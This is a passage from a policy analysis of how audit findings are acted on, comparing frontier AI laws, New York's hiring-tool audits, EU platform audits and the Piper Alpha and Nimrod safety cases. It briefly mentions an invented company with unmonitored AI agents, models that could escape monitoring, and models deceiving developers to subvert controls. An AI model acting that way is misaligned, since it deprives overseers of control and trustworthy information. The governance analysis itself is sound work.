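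A developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on site. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. These rules cover part of what the AI Evaluator Forum asks for under independence. The text does not specify whether a large commercial relationship, such as a consultancy's business installing the developer's models, would count as a financial interest.

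The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations from the law and recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power. This assessment could reveal, for example, that the head of safety cannot delay a launch.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Illinois does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, reply to them or give reasons for refusing them. The EU's Digital Services Act does have a rule of that kind for large online platforms.

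The Act does not require the developer to show the report to its board either. It requires more when an employee who works on safety incidents gives a warning through the company's anonymous reporting channel. The company must update that employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. An engineer who reported the second cluster through this channel would therefore have a right to monthly updates, which the Act does not give to the auditor who reported the same thing.

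An adverse audit can still have legal consequences, because a developer that breaks its own framework is breaking the law. If the invented company's framework promises to monitor all internal agents and the auditor finds that a fifth of them are unmonitored, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The report also makes it risky for the company to go on claiming that it follows its framework. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and the company would find it hard to rely on that exception after its own auditor had told it the claim was false.

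If the framework instead promises only to monitor agents "as appropriate", the same auditor, with the same evidence, might have to conclude that the company has substantially complied. The law therefore gives developers a reason to draft vaguely, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague drafting in 2025, when developers were writing their frameworks under much less legal pressure. A developer can also weaken its framework after a bad report, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

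The penalties in Illinois are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, would pay at most 0.005% of its revenue for a first violation there, while the EU could fine it €600 million. A launch delay of a few days would probably cost such a company more than the Illinois penalty. Public embarrassment may be the stronger incentive, so it matters how much of the report the company redacts. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit.

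Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the Act gives nobody the power to halt a model because of an audit.

### California and New York

California's main frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same definitions and requirements as the Illinois law, but they do not require an audit. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both states, but it was dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If a developer in either state hires an assessor anyway, these laws do not specify what it must do with the report.

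These laws do require developers to report incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. But a weakness alone does not count as an incident. The Illinois definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An assessor's finding that a model *could* escape monitoring does not trigger the reporting deadline, because the assessor has not found a case in which a model did.

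In all three states, the attorney general enforces the law. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that California's law does not expressly rule them out and separately allows covered employees to sue over retaliation. The right to sue over retaliation could help an engineer who was fired for talking to an assessor, but it does not let the assessor force a repair.

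In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organisations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also convened a group of experts, who are due to recommend in November whether the state should require developers to admit embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

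Both would mainly improve detection, which achieves little if nobody has to act on the assessors' findings. A requirement to embed assessors would do more if it came with a duty to respond to them. The group's two questions, as reported, do not cover such a duty.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, does cover how companies respond to an audit. According to *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune (Desai, 2026), developers are to monitor risks and establish internal controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether those controls work. Internal teams are to address the risks identified, and an independent board committee is to oversee both the findings and the company's response.

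On paper, this closes a gap that Illinois left. The invented company's safety committee would have to check what the head of safety and the head of product did about the second cluster, but it would still need to meet before the launch.

But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Illinois law has legal force but, unlike the accord, does not require a response to an audit.

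| Question | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois, from 2028 | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | The AI Office, through the documentation that signatories of the Code submit. | The developer, and then two state bodies in redacted form. | Whoever the developer's contract with the assessor names. Neither law requires an audit. | The developer, with a board committee overseeing findings. |
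| Who must answer it, and by when? | The developer, if the Commission requests a measure. | Nobody. The developer has 30 days to publish the report. | Nobody. | The developer's internal teams, as a voluntary commitment. |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The Commission may decline to act. A developer that refuses a measure risks a fine, which it can challenge in court. | The developer, without giving reasons, unless it is breaking the law or its own framework. | The developer, with much the same limits. | The developer, without legal penalty. |
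| Who can stop the activity? | The developer. The Commission can request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. | The developer. | The developer. | The developer. |
| Who checks the repair? | The AI Office, if it chooses to evaluate the model. | The next annual auditor, if the weakness is a matter of compliance. | Nobody outside, unless the developer invites them. | The outside auditor could, when it next assesses the controls. |
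| Who outside learns of it? | The AI Office. The public may learn little. | The public, through a summary and a redacted report. | The public sees summaries of risk assessments. States receive incident reports. | Whoever the developer tells, unless another law applies. |

### Voluntary or compulsory

The Trump administration's case for voluntary action is mainly about keeping America's lead in AI. Around the time of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Levi and colleagues note that his administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

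There are also practical arguments for voluntary action that do not depend on who is ahead. It is faster: the six companies signed about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the first Illinois audits are more than a year away and the EU is still working out whether its law covers testing. A compulsory audit can also be worse than a voluntary one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The embedded assessments fit this argument fairly well, since METR and Redwood learned things at OpenAI that a check against a written framework would probably have missed.

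Critics reply that a voluntary system leaves too much to the company being assessed. Desai says the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. She is right that a company could choose a lenient assessor and a narrow scope and claim to have met the commitment, though her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

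Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to holding back because they hope the company will invite them again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, compares the arrangement to the rating of bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for assessors, an idea Anthropic also supports. Making audits compulsory does not by itself remove this conflict of interest, since in Illinois the developer will still choose and pay its auditor.

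How much these objections matter depends on what acting on the finding would cost the company. Voluntary arrangements have worked reasonably well for cheap repairs, but there is no clear public example yet of a developer accepting a long delay because an outside assessor told it to. A legal duty would be most useful in that situation, but neither the accord nor the Illinois law creates one.

### Testers and investigators without a power to order repairs

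The UK AI Security Institute can test frontier models, but Parliament has not given it the power to order a developer to delay a launch or repair a model, so its influence depends on persuading the developer.

The institute's lack of power probably helps it get access, since developers risk less by letting in a body that cannot punish them. It is a disadvantage when a developer disagrees with a finding, because the institute can tell ministers or the public but the developer can still launch. The EU's AI Office could take such a disagreement to the Commission, which can demand measures.

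Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make testing compulsory under federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. The bill would change little after a finding unless it also required action on the test results. It could also affect Illinois, whose law lets developers comply by following a federal law instead if that law requires substantially equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

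Two legal actions could matter sooner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating AI developers, and California is suing OpenAI over alleged losses of control. Neither action arose from a developer's failure to respond to an audit, but a settlement or court order could require a company to accept an outside monitor and carry out its recommendations. No American frontier AI law now requires this.

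An ignored audit could also become evidence against the developer. The EU can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a company with a written warning in its files would struggle to claim that it could not have known. This gives managers a reason to deal with findings even where no law requires it. It also gives them a reason to commission narrower assessments, or to ask for the worst findings orally so that there is no written record.

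## Audits of hiring tools in New York and online platforms in Europe

Two laws outside frontier AI already require yearly independent audits of algorithms, so there is a record of what companies do with the results. New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first audits under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024. New York employers must publish a summary of their audit but do not have to act on it, while the EU law requires platforms to respond to their auditor's recommendations within a month and explain any they reject.

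### The impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The rules that accompany the law define the *impact ratio*, the central number in the audit.

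A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The impact ratio for women is then

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

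American employers often compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the New York law, explains that a lower ratio suggests a tool may be discriminating and that someone should investigate, but does not prove discrimination. The tool in the example would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.8.

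Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show in the broader groups. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82. Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33, measured against Hispanic men, the highest-scoring group. But the example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have been 0.44.

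Small groups give unstable results, so an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

### No duty to act on a poor ratio

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require any specific action based on the results of an audit. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 can post the number and keep using the tool. Using a tool that has not had an audit breaks the law even if the tool is perfectly fair, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

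Other discrimination law still applies. Local Law 144 expressly preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, so a woman the tool rejected could use the published 0.67 as evidence. Some places also regulate the outcome directly. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if it has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

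This division of labour gives employers a reason to hide poor audit results. An employer that publishes a poor ratio complies with one law but provides evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under another. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that hiding a bad audit risks less money than publishing it.

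The law also makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit, even though the vendor is better able to fix the tool. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which could retrain the models. The employer and its auditor usually cannot see the model's training data or inner workings. The employer can stop using the tool or give its score less weight.

The law may not apply if the employer gives the score less weight. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs the output more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview can therefore avoid the audit requirement, while a competitor using identical software has to comply because it relies on the score more heavily.

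### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* describes an attempt to count the employers that had published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates, along with well-known internship providers. They checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the students had missed something.

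Eighteen employers had published audits and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool, but only 11 had done both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or has hidden its audit. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards employers of graduates, so the results may not apply to employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

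Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the search began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The evidence is indirect, but employers probably withhold some of their worst results.

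### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department examined 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

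Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department had therefore examined employers that had at least published something, and it relied on complaints to find the others. But three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

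The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten and part of another, including those for better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that mostly waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

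Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November advice to clients, notes that the department has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms benefit when employers worry about enforcement, as does Timko and Schmidt's employer, which sells these audits. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more and better audits, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't require an employer to act on a ratio of 0.67.

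### How Article 37 works

The EU's Digital Services Act has a comply-or-explain rule, which New York lacks. Article 37 sets out a five-step process for very large online platforms and search engines. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints the legal text on the platform's reply.

1. **Audit.** At least once a year, the platform hires an independent auditor to assess whether it complies with its duties under the Act.
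2. **Opinion.** The auditor gives a positive opinion, a negative one, or one that is "positive with comments".
3. **Recommendations.** If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable for them.
4. **Reply.** Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an *implementation report* that sets out what it will do. If it refuses a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other measures it has taken to deal with the breach.
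5. **Disclosure.** The platform sends the audit report to the European Commission and the national authority, and has to publish its reports within a three-month limit, as EU Reporter explains.

The platform may refuse the auditor's remedy, but it still has to comply with the Act. Suppose an auditor finds that users can't easily report illegal posts and recommends a button beside every post. The platform may redesign its menu instead. If users still can't find the reporting form, the platform is still in breach, whatever its reasons for refusing the button.

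The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and can fine them for breaches, but Article 37 does not require it to rule on each refusal to follow an auditor's recommendation. In its rules for the audits, the Commission says that audits can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision" and describes them as one source among several. A platform that gives poor reasons for a refusal therefore risks enforcement action, but nobody has to tell it whether its reasons are good enough.

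A month's wait matters less for a platform that is already running than for an AI developer about to launch a model.

### Findings at Meta, Google and X

Meta's first audit shows how a finding moves through these steps. According to Meta (2024), three of the findings were that its transparency reports needed more information, such as a breakdown of its content moderation by type of violation. Without that breakdown, a reader who sees the total number of removed posts can't tell how many involved fraud and how many involved hate speech. Meta did not contest these three findings in its public account. It said it was working on solutions and referred readers to the plans in its implementation reports.

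Meta wrote this in November 2024, before a second audit could test the result, so it shows only that Meta promised a repair. The repair was also fairly easy, because Meta had to publish more detail about decisions it was already making, which takes much less work than changing how it recommends posts. In this respect the case resembles the bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of METR finding it.

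Platforms use their right to refuse. The accounting firm EY completed its second yearly audit of Google's platforms and search engine in August 2025. The implementation report by Google (2025) describes what the company has done or will do about EY's recommendations and explains why it will not implement some of them, so readers can judge its reasons. None of the AI arrangements described so far requires a developer to publish such a document after an assessment, though Charnock and colleagues propose something close to it.

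The next audit checks only indirectly whether a platform has repaired a breach. The second audit report of X (2025), the platform formerly called Twitter, covers August 2024 to June 2025. The auditor, which X (2025) names as BDO in its reply to the audit, states that it did not apply its examination procedures to the information in X's implementation report. It did assess whether X's systems complied with the Act during that period, so it could still have found a breach that X had failed to repair. But a reader who wants to know whether X kept a particular promise has to compare the documents.

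Timing makes the comparison harder. EY reported on Google in late August 2025, covering a period that had ended on 31 May. Google then had a month to reply. If the next audit period began on 1 June, almost four months of it had passed when the reply was due. A third audit could therefore find the same breach even if Google fixed it as soon as it had promised to.

The first audit report of X (2024) leaves out every obligation for which there was too little evidence to give any level of assurance. This is more honest than guessing, but without a conclusion there is presumably no recommendation for the platform to accept or refuse. A platform that keeps poor records could therefore have less to explain than one that keeps good records.

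The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the published audits and found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit report by December 2025, although their first reports were due that year.

| Question | New York City's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | The employer, or the vendor if it arranged the audit. | The platform, then the Commission and a national authority. |
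| Who must answer it, and by when? | Nobody. | The platform, within one month of receiving recommendations. |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The employer, without giving reasons, unless it is breaking other discrimination law. | The platform may refuse a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. It must still comply with the Act. |
| Who can stop the activity? | The employer. The city can act if there is no valid audit, but not because of a poor ratio. | The platform. The auditor can only recommend. |
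| Who checks the repair? | Next year's audit produces a new ratio, but nobody has to compare it with the old one. | Next year's auditor, indirectly, and the Commission if it chooses to investigate. |
| Who outside learns of it? | The public, through a summary on the employer's website, if the employer posts one. | The public, through the audit report and the implementation report. |

### Auditors chosen and paid by the platform

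Under Article 37, as in Illinois, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. If auditors who hope to be rehired recommend only what the client is willing to do, platforms will have few recommendations to refuse, and the comply-or-explain rule will look more successful than it is.

The Act has several safeguards against this. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. A firm must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In the year before and the year after an audit, it must not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited. New York has similar but simpler rules. An auditor there must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

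These rules guard against direct bribes better than against an auditor's hope of being rehired. Google appointed EY again for its second audit, and under a ten-year limit a firm in its second year could keep the work for eight more years. This doesn't mean EY was lenient, and a returning auditor is better at noticing what the client hasn't fixed because it knows what it found the year before.

Publication is probably the stronger safeguard. Platforms and auditors must use standard templates, so outsiders can compare how strictly different firms judged the same obligation. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviewed the first reports, from 19 providers, and called for improvements by auditors, regulators and civil society. A similar review of New York's hiring tools would first require searching hundreds of websites.

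According to the DSA Observatory's review, platforms defined some of the benchmarks for compliance themselves. This would be a problem even with a perfectly independent auditor. If the Act requires a platform to act quickly on complaints and the platform defines "quickly" as within ten days, an auditor who accepts that benchmark will pass a platform that takes nine, and the platform will have no recommendation to answer. Platforms are supposed to describe any changes to their benchmarks in the standard template for implementation reports, as the first reply by X (2024) illustrates, so readers can at least see whether a platform changed its benchmark after an adverse finding.

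## Safety cases offshore and in military aviation

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Two years earlier, consultants had told its operator, Occidental, that a long gas fire on Piper Alpha would be almost impossible to fight. Occidental's managers did not believe such a fire would happen and kept the platform running. For comparison, an online platform in the EU now has a month to answer its auditor in writing.

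Britain responded by shifting the burden of argument to the operator of an offshore installation, who must now persuade a regulator that the installation is acceptably safe before running it. The operator makes this argument in a safety case. Safety cases can fail badly. The one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did not deal with the fire hazard that killed 14 people in 2006.

### What Occidental knew about a gas fire

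Piper Alpha began producing oil in 1976, and Occidental added a gas plant two years later. Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that the designers had planned for fire, and that nobody properly reconsidered the plans when gas brought a risk of explosion. The new equipment stood beside the control room and below the living quarters. High-pressure gas pipelines connected the platform to its neighbours.

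On the night of the disaster, workers restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its relief valve and put a loose cover over the opening. As little as 30 kg of liquefied gas leaked out and exploded. Burning oil then heated the pipelines. The first burst 20 minutes after the explosion and released about three tonnes of gas per second. Two more burst within the next hour, and the living quarters, where at least 81 men were sheltering, slid into the sea.

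In a 2018 speech, Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, described three written warnings about such a fire. In 1986 the consultants advised that the pipelines would take hours to depressurise, so they would keep fuelling a fire. In 1987 a member of Occidental's loss prevention department pointed to an even greater danger to the people on board and to plans for abandoning the platform. Early in 1988 the facilities engineering manager advised that the structure could fail within 10 to 15 minutes.

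An outside assessor had therefore detected the weakness, two employees had added to the finding, and management knew about it. The process failed at the third step, the decision to act. Managers rejected seabed valves that could have cut off the gas, and fireproofing for the steel structure, because they considered both impractical. They relied instead on the platform's emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, both of which the first explosion made useless.

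According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, the managers considered a large gas fire unlikely because the platform already had protective systems. This reasoning overlooked the possibility that an explosion could also destroy those systems, a mistake that is easy to repeat. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a serious explosion happens once in 1,000 years of operation and the protective systems fail one time in 100. An uncontrolled fire would then happen once in 100,000 years if the two events are independent, but once in 1,000 years if the explosion always destroys the protective systems.

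A proper analysis might have exposed this mistake, but the managers had not systematically identified and assessed the hazards. Cullen found that they had relied on "merely a qualitative opinion". The consultants could not check this opinion as they could have checked a calculation.

Smaller findings also went unaddressed. A fire protection audit in 1983 had recommended that Occidental stop switching the fire pumps to manual control whenever divers were in the water. The practice continued, understandably, because a pump had sucked a diver into a pipe a few years earlier, though he survived. Other platforms switched their pumps to manual only when divers were close to the inlets. On Piper Alpha the pumps were on manual most of the time, and during the fire nobody could reach them.

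Water might not have helped much anyway. Tests in May 1988 showed that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit part of the platform were blocked. Occidental had known about blockages since 1984 and had agreed to replace the pipes, but the work was behind schedule. The company accepted the finding and ordered the repair, but the fourth step failed.

Government inspectors visited regularly and found deficiencies. They had investigated the death of a worker on Piper Alpha in 1987, which exposed weaknesses in how one shift told the next about unfinished maintenance. Occidental pleaded guilty and was fined, but did not substantially improve the handover system. Ten months after the death, another handover failure led workers to restart the pump.

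In the parliamentary debate on Cullen's report (Hansard, 1990), the Labour MP Frank Dobson said that the government had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the inspectorate had grown and was recruiting. Cullen's more basic objection was that the system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, which an inspector could not learn by looking at equipment.

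The Lord Advocate, Scotland's most senior law officer, was responsible for deciding whether to prosecute Occidental over the disaster (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), and no prosecution followed.

### Permission to operate

The government accepted Cullen's 106 recommendations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore safety from the energy department, says the first safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. The current rules for most British waters, the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, divide the work among three parties.

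The operator writes the safety case, in which it must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, explain how it controls them, and show that its management system is adequate. It must also show that people would have a refuge from fire and smoke and a way off the installation. Once the case is in force, the operator must follow it, revise it when circumstances change, and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

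The regulator, now the HSE working with the government's offshore environmental regulator, accepts or refuses the case. Running an installation without an accepted case is a criminal offence.

**Independent verifiers** examine the equipment that safety most depends on, such as shutdown valves and fire pumps. The operator arranges these examinations and must record any reservations the verifiers have about its list of critical equipment. Much like internal auditors under the three lines model, the verifiers must not check their own work.

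Under these rules, Occidental could still have rejected the seabed valves, but it would have had to explain how people would survive a pipeline fire without them. An examiner could also have asked whether the shutdown valves would work after an explosion. If Occidental had no good answer, the regulator could have refused the safety case. Occidental would have had to resolve the consultants' warning before it could operate, whereas in 1986 its managers could reject it.

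The regulator has the most influence before an installation starts up, because the installation cannot start until the regulator accepts the safety case. After that, it keeps running unless somebody intervenes. A finding in the fifth year of operation therefore has less force than the same finding at the design stage, although the duty to revise the case gives the regulator a reason to ask about it.

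Even the first acceptance came late for existing platforms. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, operators had submitted drafts for every installation by November 1993, and the HSE had accepted them all two years later, more than seven years after the disaster. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the HSE was lenient or operators improved weak drafts until they passed.

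### Why acceptance leaves responsibility with the operator

Wakeham told Parliament that the primary responsibility for safety "has always been, and will always remain, with the operator". When the regulator, the HSE, accepts a safety case, it finds the operator's argument adequate but does not guarantee that the installation is safe. An operator can't use that acceptance as a defence after an accident.

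This makes sense because the operator's staff are on the installation every day, while an inspector is there for a few days at a time. In a later debate (Hansard, 1991), a speaker relayed Cullen's view that a regulator cannot be expected to take direct responsibility for the ongoing management of safety. Inspectors can intervene directly, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The same reasoning led Cullen to prefer rules that set goals over rules that prescribe particular equipment. Macleod and Richardson argue that no set of general rules can cover every eventuality, and that people become complacent when they think inspectors and rules will keep them safe. But it takes more skill to judge whether someone has met a goal than to see whether a required valve is there. Only an engineer who knows about explosions can judge whether an argument about them is sound, and Wakeham said the government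 had found such people hard to recruit. The government also kept some detailed rules alongside the goals.

Cullen wanted operators to audit their own safety management and the regulator to review those audits. This guards against a safety case that is well written but not followed. Piper Alpha had a written procedure for handing over unfinished maintenance, but workers routinely disregarded it.

### Whether the regime reduced harm

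Thirty years after Piper Alpha, British waters had not seen another platform disaster on that scale. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters are rare. Suppose that without any reform they would have happened at random, once every 25 years on average. The chance of a 30-year period without one would then be

e^(−30/25) = 0.30

So even if the reforms had done nothing, there would have been a nearly one in three chance of this record. Other changes in the same years also make it hard to credit safety cases. Before Cullen reported, the government had introduced new rules on emergency shutdown valves and given workers elected safety representatives. The HSE also replaced a department that had been responsible for both oil production and safety.

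Near misses are a better measure of safety than disasters because they are more frequent, and their record is less reassuring. The Press and Journal reports that in 2018 the HSE warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, and told the industry to reduce gas leaks. A survey by DNV GL, a technical adviser to the industry, found that nearly half of oil and gas professionals thought companies had invested too little in safety. DNV GL sells safety advice and so had a commercial interest in that finding, but the HSE had no such interest, and it had accepted the safety cases of the installations it was warning about.

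The regime probably helped, since it forced operators to do the analysis that Occidental had skipped, but how much it helped is unclear.

### Three organisations and one safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger had existed for decades. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry for the defence secretary and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

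The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years before the accident, when the aircraft had been flying for about three decades. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. As the passages quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* describe, three organisations were involved:

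- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, identified and analysed the hazards.
- **The Nimrod Integrated Project Team**, part of the ministry, was the customer. It owned the risk and had to decide what to do about each hazard.
- **QinetiQ**, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, and both include hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe.

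An unfinished hazard list is still useful if the next person to use it knows it is unfinished. But the review found that BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. Parallel Project Training reports that for many of these hazards, the company's only recommendation was "further work".

The other two could have discovered this by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team did not read them carefully and that QinetiQ supported the work without reading them at all. The team had hired the manufacturer, which knew the aircraft best, and had an independent adviser who raised no objection. The manufacturer had told QinetiQ's representatives that the job was done. The team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and mistakenly classified H73 as tolerable, which nobody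 noticed.

An invented calculation shows how much protection the ministry lost. If three reviewers read a document independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a fatal error, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If two of the organisations rely on the third, the probability is 0.3, eleven times as high as if all three worked independently. The ministry paid for something like three independent organisations but got something close to two relying on the third. The two arrangements look the same from outside because both produce a document with three organisations behind it.

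There was another chance to catch the error in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. The review called this a missed "wake up call". A failure in the same system should have prompted someone to recheck the analysis of H73, but by then the safety case seemed to have settled the matter.

### Paper safety

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) argues that the failure went beyond three careless organisations. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief and didn't expect it to reveal anything.

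He called the result "paper safety". Safety cases had become long and obscure, contractors wrote them as a matter of routine, and the people who operated the equipment contributed too little. Audits checked the process rather than the substance. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for dangers, and wanted them short, easy to understand and written in-house. He argued that a ministry could still buy expertise but had to understand the subject well enough to question what it was buying.

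I don't think the Nimrod's history shows that safety cases don't work, since nobody outside the ministry had to accept the case before the aircraft flew. The project team commissioned the document, judged it and managed the aircraft. An outside regulator with time to read the reports would probably have noticed that 40% of the hazards were open. But a regulator can also skim, and Haddon-Cave's complaints about length and obscurity apply to any document that an official has to read.

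### The duty holder

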